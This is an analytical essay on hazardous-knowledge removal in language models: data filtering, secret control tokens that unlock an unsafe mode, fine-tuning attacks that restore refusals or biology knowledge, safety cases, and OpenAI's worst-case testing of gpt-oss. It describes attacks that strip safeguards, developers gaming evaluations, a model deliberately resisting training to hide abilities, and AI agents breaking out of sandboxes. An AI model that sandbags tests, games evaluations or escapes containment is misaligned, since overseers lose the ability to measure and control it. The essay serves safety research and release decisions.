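2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous.

Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that matches the blocklist, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' general ability outside biology.

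Measuring the loss of knowledge turned out to be harder than it looks. In the standard WMDP biology test, simply choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test in which the model never sees the options together, and has to assign the correct answer the highest probability. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. (The 46% figure is also a reason for caution about WMDP scores for other methods, including Token Inoculation, although a shortcut cannot explain a jump from 10% to 80% when only the token changes.)

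The attack fine-tuned the models on the biology papers behind the blocklist for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times better than models with the best existing safeguards. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore any of the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that retrains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activations.

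A model pretrained on filtered data passed 60% on hazardous biology after 126 steps in Rosati and colleagues' tests, which looks much less encouraging. This result is hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps, because they removed questions with obvious shortcuts and stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached about 50% on the standard test. Rosati and colleagues' model may have learned some biology but also how to take the test. The gap still shows that the 10,000-step figure applies to one kind of attack and is not a general guarantee.

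O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that resisting 10,000 training steps is enough protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think finding good training material is a more serious obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and text with truly dangerous details should be harder to get. By this argument, an attacker may need a large collection of expert text to teach a filtered model, while a handful of expert answers can be enough to unlock a conditioned one.

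### What a filtered model can still do

Someone who has the weights can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only after reading a particular biology abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this and also improved resistance to several other attacks. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract included.

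This weakness may matter less than it seems when the dangerous text is easy to find, since a person could read it without the model. It matters more if the model can combine sources or explain steps the reader wouldn't understand. The questions did not test this, because each answer was in a single abstract.

Teaching the models false biology gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the false papers near the end of pretraining. The false papers seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but they often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that they still taught the models enough about the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

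Instead of using a control token, a developer can also rely on the model's ability to use supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use research. The database would serve the same purpose as the control token c, but it would sit outside the weights, so the company could later publish the model and keep the database private.

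### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data discards a lot of harmless text along with the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of general biology.

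A classifier with 224 million parameters used the text on both sides of each token to rate it as medical or not. Tokens rated as medical were handled in one of two ways. Loss masking lets the model being trained read the token but not learn to predict it. Token removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The effect of filtering can be measured as a compute slowdown, C/C₀, where C is the computation used to train a filtered model and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size, which suggests that filtering would work even better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

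The slowdown measures what the model did not learn in pretraining. Someone who has the weights doesn't need to repeat pretraining, because the model has already learned English and general biology. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model up to the unfiltered model's level. The table compares these results with those for RMU and shows what happened when they trained the models to refuse medical questions.

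| Filtering method | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to RMU | Behaviour after refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times as much | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions |
| Tokens, loss masking | 3 times as much | Refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model |
| Tokens, removal | 13 times as much | Refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on ordinary requests |

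The 13-fold advantage is much smaller than the factor of 7,000, and it is over a method that fails quickly. Larger models also needed less medical text relative to their pretraining, although RMU weakened faster with size than filtering did. Document filtering's factor of 1.5 is far below the factor of more than ten in *Deep Ignorance*. Both studies found that filtering has an advantage, but its size remains uncertain because they differ in model size, subject, comparison method and measure of recovery.

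### Does a model need to know what it refuses?

Lee and colleagues object to filtering because hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap. When they mapped questions by the model's internal state, 43% of the virology questions fell in the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. A model that cannot tell harmless questions from dangerous ones has to refuse some of the former or answer some of the latter. Their training experiment suggests that better hazardous knowledge makes refusals more selective. Maini and colleagues found that models pretrained on only the safest text complied more with harmful requests, which seems to support the same conclusion.

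Filtering worked for biology but gave mixed results for general harmfulness. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can remove the knowledge. A model can pick up a willingness to comply or to write abuse from all kinds of text, and can show it without knowing precise facts. They also tested variants of Maini and colleagues' filtered model and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

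Rathi and Radford's refusal results are more direct evidence against the claim that a model has to know a subject to refuse it well. They suggest that the model only has to recognise text unlike anything it has learned, which is easier than judging whether familiar text is dangerous. The experiments also give the claim some support. The filtered models separated medicine from other subjects almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse a whole subject, but it may be poor at refusing only part of it.

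How much precision the developer loses by filtering therefore depends on how narrow the filter can be. If the model should refuse almost every request about the removed material, it has little need to distinguish between those requests. If the filter removes most of virology, students and vaccine researchers lose a useful model, and refusal training cannot give them correct answers. Lee and colleagues add that developers have to pretrain again if they change their definition of hazardous material.

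These are good reasons to keep the knowledge in a model that stays on the developer's servers. They are much weaker for an open release, because the benefit of precise refusals depends on the developer controlling the token. A more selective default would still spare honest users some needless refusals, but it would not restrain anyone who sets the token. For material dangerous enough to justify losing the knowledge, filtering is the better choice for published weights. A developer that also wants a model with the full knowledge can train one separately and keep it private, but this requires a second pretraining run.

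## What can a safety case claim about behaviour that depends on a token?

A developer can argue that a model with a control token is safe to offer through an API, provided outsiders can neither set the token nor take the weights. The developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of the hazardous behaviour, which is the argument that would still apply after an open-weight release.

### How a safety case is built

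A safety case consists of a claim, the setting in which the claim should hold, evidence, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties acceptable safety to a given context, so the same model can be acceptably safe in one setting but not in another.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapt the method, which six British industries already use, to the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. Their framework has six steps:

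1. Describe the whole system, including the software and people around the model, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as someone using the model to develop a weapon of mass destruction.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that the weights are secure or that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts, such as a model together with the filter that checks its output.
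5. Estimate the risk that each part causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Estimate the risk that several parts cause one together.

A control token matters most in steps 1 and 3. For an API, the system includes the serving stack, and the developer has to justify the assumption that only the stack sets the token. For an open-weight release, the developer supplies only the weights and cannot justify any assumption about who sets the token.

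The estimate also covers a fixed period, the deployment window. For Clymer and colleagues, a case succeeds if the probability of a catastrophe during this window is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%. They want regulators to reassess a system before anyone extends the window, and auditors to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case. These safeguards do little for published weights, because the window has no end and revoking approval does not delete copies.

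*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies the method to cyberattacks. It starts with risk models, which describe how someone could use a model to do harm. It then derives proxy tasks from these risk models, as tests that stand in for the harmful act. Finally, it specifies the test conditions and links the results to the main claim through a series of narrower claims, each with its own evidence. The template is a proof of concept, and many of its details remain uncertain.

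Developers have only recently begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". These guidelines cover training and not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Its protections include sandboxing and monitoring, which work only where the developer runs the model.

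### What an inability argument has to show

Most arguments about dangerous models concern either what a model can do or what people and other systems will let it do. In a safety case, an inability argument is that the model cannot do the harmful thing, whoever uses it, and a control argument is that it cannot do so with restrictions in place. Clymer and colleagues also describe trustworthiness arguments, that a model could cause harm but reliably won't, and deference arguments, which rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

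Their standard inability argument has to establish six things:

- A red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, has worked out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted model, for instance one with public weights.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
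- The model will go on failing throughout the deployment window, even if it keeps learning or someone modifies it.
- The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies.

A control token doesn't help with any of these. The argument starts from an unrestricted model, so the testers have to supply the token themselves. Even if they forgot, the fine-tuning would probably remove the refusals.

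Control and trustworthiness arguments both require secure weights. A token that suppresses a hazardous behaviour is a control measure in this sense, because it works only while the developer controls the model's input.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will mostly use inability arguments, but that these arguments will become less important as models improve and cross the thresholds for dangerous capability. Developers will then have to argue that those capabilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. This is a particular problem for open releases, because the control and trustworthiness arguments that would replace inability arguments depend on secure weights.

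Keeping one hazardous subject out of a model might make an inability argument about that subject possible for longer. Clymer and colleagues note that some attacks require specific facts, however capable the attacker is. For example, a cyberattack may be impossible without some knowledge of the target's operating system. But they rate arguments from missing knowledge as moderately strong at best, because many ways around a developer's controls, such as persuading people to help, require no special facts.

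### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

A developer can make four different claims about a hazardous behaviour. Only the top two in the table could support an inability argument.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Effect of someone else setting the token |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the behaviour | Records of the training data, and tests of how hard the behaviour is to teach | None, because there is nothing for the token to bring out |
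| The model learned it and the developer removed it | Tests with every trained token, fine-tuning attacks, and comparison with a model that never learned it | None if the removal worked |
| The model does not show it by default | Tests without a control token, using varied prompts and templates | The claim stays true but does not limit what that person can get |
| The model does not show it while the developer controls the token | Tests of the whole serving stack, and evidence that the weights and the token are secure | The claim no longer applies |

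A developer that claims its model never learned a dangerous ability has to test the finished model as well as show that it filtered the training data. Casper and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues (2025) in which one form of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and they complain that developers often don't publish how much data they removed. They also cite evidence that models can piece together knowledge from scattered hints, so a dangerous ability might emerge from documents that each passed the filter.

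The developer should also state whether the claim covers a model that can look things up. Human experts are better than other people at finding answers online, and Casper and colleagues expect models with expert knowledge to have the same advantage. To their knowledge, however, nobody has tested how much worse large models without that knowledge do with the same sources. Until someone does, a developer can claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but not that it would be useless to someone who supplies the relevant papers.

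**Removed.** This claim needs a number. Let h(c, T) be the share of hazardous test tasks that the model completes with control token c after further training T, and let τ be the highest acceptable share. The claim is then

h(c, T) ≤ τ for every c and every T that costs at most B,

where B is the attacker's budget. Without a stated budget the claim is almost certainly false, since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The developer also has to explain why B exceeds what realistic attackers would spend.

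The developer claims only that the behaviour is **not shown by default**, meaning h(∅, no training) ≤ τ. This claim is about the weights, so it remains true after release, and it is useful to honest people who run the model as published.

Ordinary tests are weak evidence about how a model behaves for someone who knows a secret token, because the tests would almost never include it. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for rare inputs that make a model misbehave badly and that testers can miss even though they turn up in use. A secret string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is an extreme case. A tester who tried a million random strings would have about a one in 10⁴⁴ chance of finding it, but someone who knows the string can use it every time.

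A model with a fully working unsafe mode could therefore get excellent results in a standard safety test. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests for tampering may encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. An outside auditor of a conditioned model should have the complete list of control tokens. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. For a conditioned model, the risk case could begin with the test results under each token.

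**The behaviour is not shown while the developer controls the token.** This claim is about the whole service. The stack supplies token c with probability q(c | x), as before, and the developer needs q to be zero for the unlocking token whenever an unauthorised person makes the request.

A safety claim has to hold for each person separately, because an average over all requests can be low even when some people have access to much riskier behaviour. Suppose the model completes 80% of hazardous tasks with the token and 10% without it, and the stack supplies the token for 1% of requests, all from approved customers. The average is then 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 10%, or 10.7%, which is close to the 10% rate without the token. But a malicious person who gets an approved account can complete 80% of the tasks, so the developer also needs evidence about how it vets its customers.

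### One model, two safety cases

The result for the protected Qwen2.5-14B model that Lee and colleagues trained depends on the setting. Clymer and colleagues give an example of a proxy task for bioweapons, which is to score above 50% on a set of questions about developing them. WMDP's biology questions are a rough substitute for that set.

For API use, the developer would claim that a member of the public cannot get the model to score above 50%. Lee and colleagues assume this kind of closed service, and their results support the claim by a wide margin. The model scores about 10% by default and about 8% when a caller types the token into the question.

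These results are not a complete safety case. The developer would also have to:

- stop callers from writing the start of the reply, where the token works;
- either refuse to sell fine-tuning or test what customers could do with it;
- hire attackers who adapt to the defence;
- show that the weights are secure.

Lee and colleagues themselves recommend their method only as one part of a layered defence.

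For an open-weight release, the developer would have to claim that nobody can get the model above 50%. The model scores 80.4% with the token, and that one result is enough to refute the claim. The Llama and Phi-4 models that Lee and colleagues protected in the same way also score above 50% with the token. Clymer and colleagues note that it is easy to show that a model has a capability but much harder to show that it lacks one.

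A high score on a proxy task does not prove that the model could help cause a catastrophe. The developer could instead test the model on a more realistic task, such as planning laboratory work, which a model of this size might well fail. But the original Qwen2.5-14B would presumably fail it too, so the safety case would rest on the model's general weakness and the token would contribute nothing.

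The same is true of an argument by comparison, another type that *Safety cases for frontier AI* mentions. The developer could soundly argue for publishing the protected model on the grounds that the original is already public, but this argument would be just as sound if the developer had never trained the token.

### How to tell removal from suppression

No single test can show that a developer has removed a behaviour. Testing with the tokens reveals trained shortcuts to the behaviour, and fine-tuning reveals abilities that no known prompt brings out. A comparison model helps distinguish recovering an ability from learning it for the first time.

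#### Supplying every trained token

Testers should pass in each token by its token ID and try it in every position used in training. Someone who tried Lee and colleagues' token only in the user's question would have concluded that it made the model safer.

Testers should also vary the chat template and the system prompt, since models can tie behaviour to ordinary markers without anyone intending it. If the developer started from another organisation's model, the developer's list of tokens may be incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often handled by many parties, any of whom could add a backdoor.

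Low scores under every token do not establish removal. When Lee and colleagues gave their model its extra round of refusal training, they did the same to a model that had only ever learned to refuse. The two then differed sharply on the open-ended hazardous questions:

| Model | Correct without the token | Correct with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Token Inoculation | 1.3% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.6% | 0.5% |

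The second model passes the token test because nobody trained it to respond to the token. But the hazardous answers are probably still in its weights, so passing the token test alone doesn't show that they were removed.

#### Fine-tuning on a small, related set

The next step is to train the model on some of the hazardous material and measure how quickly it recovers the rest. Testers should divide the questions so that the training examples do not contain the answers to the test questions. If a few dozen examples restore the model's score on questions about other facts, the model must already have known those facts. If the score rises only on material the examples covered, the model is more likely to be learning it for the first time.

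A score can also rise because the model has learned how to take the test. Testers can estimate this effect by training a second copy on harmless questions in the same format, then subtract it.

Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, the best available method for this kind of test. A failed attempt with reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, since that method mainly strengthens or weakens things the model already tries. Supervised fine-tuning can fail too, for several reasons:

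- the model might be able to do the task, but in a different way from the examples;
- the training process itself might go wrong, for instance because of a bad learning rate;
- the examples might be too few or too similar;
- a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately resist the training to hide what it can do.

Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand well when the method can be trusted.

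Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. Anyone who has the weights can also remove some of them, store them at lower precision, merge the model with another, or push its internal activations in a chosen direction. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning. They cite Che and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that safety measures which withstand some kinds of tampering can fail against others. No existing test suite covers the full range of tampering, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the resources an attack requires. Some count training steps, while others count tokens, computation or human effort.

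#### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

The effort needed to recover knowledge is hard to interpret without a baseline. If K is the effort needed to bring a treated model up to a given score, and K₀ is the effort needed for a similar model that never saw the hazardous text, then K/K₀ is a rough measure of removal. A value near 1 means that the treated model needs about as much effort as the model that never saw the text, while a value near 0 means that most of the knowledge was still there.

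Rosati and colleagues' retraining experiments allow a rough calculation. Taking the filtered model's 126 steps at the highest learning rate as K₀ gives these values for their versions of Llama 3.1-8B:

| Defence | Steps to pass 60% | K/K₀ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.08 |
| RMU | 23 | 0.18 |
| NPO | 46 | 0.37 |
| TAR | 66 | 0.52 |

None of the defences comes close to removal by this measure, although TAR gets about halfway. The figures are approximate because the filtered model was pretrained separately and differs from Llama in other ways.

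A proper comparison needs two models that differ only in whether the hazardous text was in their training data, like the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*. For a frontier model, that means paying for pretraining twice. A developer could run the comparison on small models and extrapolate, but would have to justify the extrapolation in the safety case.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

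An attacker needs only one method that works, so what matters is the cost of the cheapest one:

C* = min_a C(a),

where C(a) is the cost of recovering the behaviour by method a. If testers succeed with some method, they know that C* is no higher than what they spent. If they spend a budget b on a method and fail, they know only that C(a) is greater than b for that method. This is a lower bound on the cost of one attack with one set of choices. It becomes a lower bound on the attacker's cost only if the testers can argue that no one would find a cheaper method.

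For example, someone who tested TAR only at Rosati and colleagues' lowest learning rate would have reported a strong defence and missed the attack at a higher rate that takes much less compute.

The same thing happens across the field. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that the defences they propose withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other groups attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since a training step usually uses several examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Even so, a safety case should give much more weight to attacks by outsiders than to attacks by the defence's designers.

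Because red teams will always miss something, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which means showing that the model falls well short of the dangerous capability. For example, if the model fails even easier versions of a task after fine-tuning, a modest improvement in attack methods is unlikely to matter. A model that refuses by default but answers when given a token already has the capability, so it has no such margin.

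For an open-weight release, the effort an attack takes also matters less than it first appears, because once one person has restored the behaviour and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it. The budget B in the safety case should therefore reflect the most capable person willing to do this, not the average misuser. Attack methods will also improve after release, while the published weights stay the same.

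### When someone steals the weights

A developer that never intends to publish its weights still has to consider theft. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses control of the token as completely as it would after an open release. The thief doesn't need to steal the token as well, since a little fine-tuning will usually have the same effect as using it.

If s is the probability of theft during the deployment window, the total risk is

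R = (1 − s) · r_API + s · r_theft,

where r_API is the risk of a catastrophe if the weights stay secure and r_theft is the risk if they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r_API is 0.02% and r_theft is 5%. To keep R below the limit of 0.1%, s has to be below about 1.6%. If the developer had really removed enough of the behaviour to halve r_theft, it could accept a probability of theft of about 3.2%. A control token lowers r_API but leaves r_theft almost unchanged, so it doesn't justify any relaxation of security. The developer has to guard the protected model as carefully as it would guard the same model without the protection.

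The default-behaviour claim is also weaker for a stolen model than for an openly released one. Most people who download a public model are honest, and many benefit from its default refusals. People who steal a model have shown that they have the skill and a motive, so good default behaviour should count for almost nothing in the part of the safety case that covers theft.

Clymer and colleagues say a developer may need to rule out AI systems, not just human thieves, getting the weights of more powerful systems out of its servers. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models on computers with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Results from such tests could support a claim that weights are secure during training,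 but they are less useful for a model in public service, which has to communicate with customers over a network.

Keeping a safety case up to date also requires secure weights. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers watch for new ways of getting more out of a model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. A developer whose weights have been stolen can still shut down its own service, but the thief's copy will keep working.

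## What follows for decisions to release weights?

A developer deciding whether to publish a token-conditioned model should assume that everyone who downloads it has the token. Publishing is then reasonable only if the unlocked model is safe enough on its own, or if it adds little to what people can already do with other open models. In the one documented case of this choice, Qihoo 360 kept its model private.

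### The model that Qihoo 360 kept back

The company's three-mode model, a version of Qwen3-8B, writes harmful text when the server puts the right random string in the system prompt. Si and colleagues explain in their code notes that they withheld this model because of the risks of its unsafe mode. They released TinyR1-Safety-8B, a variant with no secret tokens. Users choose its mode with plain words in the system prompt, such as "Safety Mode: Positive" for helpful and lawful replies or "Safety Mode: Rejective" for refusals.

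It is unclear whether the variant learned the unsafe mode. Si and colleagues write that it shares "the same core architecture and training pipeline" with the withheld model and exposes only safe behaviours. The team trained the original model on constructive, harmful and refusing replies. For the variant, they may have left out the harmful replies or included them under a label that the company doesn't advertise. The same uncertainty applies to Qihoo 360's *MergeR1-32B*, a larger open model that also takes "Safety Mode: Positive" as an instruction. The company reports fine-tuning it on 20,000 samples and lists no unsafe mode, but does not describe the safety data.

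The difference matters because a label in plain words is much easier to guess than a string of eight random characters. If the variant learned an unsafe mode labelled in the same style as the others, publishing the variant in this form would have weakened the protection. Outsiders could try likely labels, which might reveal such a mode but could not rule one out. The developers could settle the question with a brief statement about the training data.

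Si and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a developer can leave out the unsafe mode and keep most of the safety improvement. They trained one model on only the constructive replies and scored it on the same 100-point safety scale as the three-mode model. On the English tests it averaged 93.0, compared with 97.6 for the three-mode model in its positive mode and 78.3 for the original Qwen3-8B, so it gained about three-quarters of the improvement. The gap was wider on HarmBench, where it scored 77.3 and the three-mode model scored 94.8. But the constructive-only model was also not trained on the refusals, so the missing unsafe replies may not explain the whole gap.

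The researchers also trained the constructive-only model to prefer both constructive replies and refusals over harmful replies. This closed the gap with the three-mode model in English, where both scored 97.6, but not in Chinese, where it scored 92.8 and the three-mode model scored 95.0. The training uses harmful replies as examples of what to avoid, so it doesn't create a mode that produces them. A developer who wants a safer public model can apparently get most or all of the three-mode model's safety benefit this way.

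Withholding the three-mode model probably protected the public only a little. The company published the training code, the data preparation scripts and a sample of the data. The base model was already public, the English prompts came from a public NVIDIA dataset, and training ran on eight GPUs. Someone with modest skills and equipment could rebuild the unsafe mode. Still, the company avoided giving a ready-made unsafe mode to people who would never have built one, and most users lost nothing they needed. But researchers can't use the original model to test how easily an attacker could find its tokens.

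### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a more general version of the problem in August 2025, when preparing to release gpt-oss. Anyone with the weights could train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests, even though it had no secret unlocking token. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. The OpenAI team instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

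They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, access to specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The team then played that role with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning its general abilities stayed intact.
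2. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning, and gave it expert data on relevant topics. Because early versions were worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, they also had another model, o3, insert errors into published protocols for gpt-oss to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The model had a command line with standard hacking tools.
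4. They compared the results with o3, which OpenAI then offered only as a service, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3 Thinking).

The table compares the fine-tuned biology model with human experts and with o3.

| Biology test | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
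| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below | One point above |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

The first row shows why testing a model's default behaviour is not enough for an open release. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the threat questions because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts.

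In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model already complied with the requests in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Without hints, it scored zero in five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker might manage that many attempts when searching open-source code but would find them hard to hide on a live system.

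OpenAI used these tests in two ways when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model with High capability can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision, and that OpenAI also considers factors such as threat models and available safeguards.

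Outside experts checked the method. METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and built a new test from protocols that are not available online.

The method applies directly to token-conditioned models, as long as the testers supply every control token before they start fine-tuning. An unlocking token removes refusals without the training that OpenAI needed to remove them.

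The results are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, that they used simple tools, and that restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining might have helped further. Their evidence about the filtering was only indirect. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving some of the data seems to have made little difference, but this is weak evidence about filters that remove nearly everything on a subject.

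### Four options for a token-conditioned model

A developer whose model has a hidden unsafe mode can keep it behind an API, publish a version without that mode, publish it after worst-case testing, or publish it as it stands. Each option is defensible in some circumstances.

#### Keep it behind an API

Of the four settings, the token works as intended only in an API. Vetted researchers can get the model's full knowledge while the public gets refusals, and the developer can still withdraw the model. If a model's unlocked mode would be dangerous, an API is by far the best option, provided the weights are secure.

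Withholding weights harms the people who need them. OpenAI argues that open models could matter especially in global health, where clinics may be unable to send private data to a foreign company or pay for its service. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Safety research also depends on open weights. Rosati and colleagues needed them to show that ten defences fail under retraining, because they could not have retrained the models through an ordinary API.

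#### Publish a version without the unsafe mode

Qihoo 360 appears to have wanted this kind of release, which gives honest users the safe behaviour, lets them see how the controls work, and requires nobody to keep a secret. The developer should start from the checkpoint saved before the token training and never train the model to produce the harmful replies, because deleting a token or suppressing its effect afterwards leaves most of the behaviour in the weights.

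Leaving out the token training keeps the developer from adding danger, but it does not reduce the danger already in the base model. Qwen3-8B, for instance, wrote the harmful replies used to train the three-mode model. If the base model is already public, as Qwen3-8B was, the developer need not worry much about the remaining danger. If the base model is private and too dangerous to publish, leaving out the token training changes little, and the developer needs a model pretrained without the hazardous material.

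#### Publish after testing every token and fine-tuning

The argument for this option is that it replaces guesses about users with a measurement of the model. If the model stays below the danger level when tested with every token and after a determined attempt to train it for harm, the developer can release it even though some people will misuse it. It doesn't matter whether the token leaks, because the testers assumed it would. The developer is best placed to run these tests, since it knows every token and what each one was trained to do.

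Few developers could repeat OpenAI's tests at the same scale. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions, and needed expert help to build some of its biology datasets. A small company could pay an outside laboratory to do the work, or release only models whose danger is easier to bound. It should set the acceptable score in advance, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

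#### Publish it as it is

The strongest argument for publishing the model unchanged is that some token-conditioned models add almost nothing to existing risk. The protected Qwen2.5-14B, for example, is about as dangerous with its token as the original model, which anyone can download. Wallace and colleagues point out that many open models already have "uncensored" versions online, so a person who wants a model that rarely refuses doesn't need a control token. Publishing would also give researchers a realistic model for studying hidden modes and how to find and remove them.

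A developer who takes this route should also publish the token, so that honest users can test and monitor the unsafe mode. The remaining objection is that a well-known string is easier to use than a fine-tuning script, and a company that releases a model that responds to one is distributing the unsafe mode under its own name.

### Why it matters that a release is permanent

OpenAI gives the impossibility of revoking access as a reason why open models have a different risk profile. A simple calculation shows how much this can change the decision. Let B be the benefit of publishing, H the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous, p the probability that it is, and d the cost of a delay. Suppose that waiting would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now is worth B − pH on average, while waiting is worth (1 − p)(B − d), because the developer then publishes only if the model is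 safe. Waiting is better when

p(H − B) > (1 − p)d.

With invented values of 10 for the benefit, 1 for the delay and 200 for the harm, waiting is better if the probability of danger is above about 0.5%. If the developer could limit the harm to 20 by withdrawing the model at the first sign of trouble, the threshold would be about 9%. The same probability of danger can therefore justify launching a service but not publishing the weights. Real tests don't show with certainty whether a model is dangerous, so waiting is worth less than this formula suggests. It is worth most when the developer still has an obvious test to run, such as supplying the unlocking token.

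### How far does the added-risk argument go?

The added risk of a release is the difference between the risk with the model public and the risk without it. Wallace and colleagues emphasised this comparison more for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little once the weights were out. The reasoning is sound within limits. If attackers already have an equally capable model, withholding a second one doesn't hinder them, but it does deprive everyone else of its benefits.

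The comparison has to be fair, however. The OpenAI team tried hard to make gpt-oss dangerous but tested the competing open models without malicious fine-tuning, and mostly without web browsing. Wallace and colleagues note that this understates what the competitors could do in the worst case, so it probably exaggerates the added risk of gpt-oss. A less careful developer could easily understate that risk by comparing its model's default behaviour with a rival's uncensored version. For a token-conditioned model, the comparison should use the score with the token.

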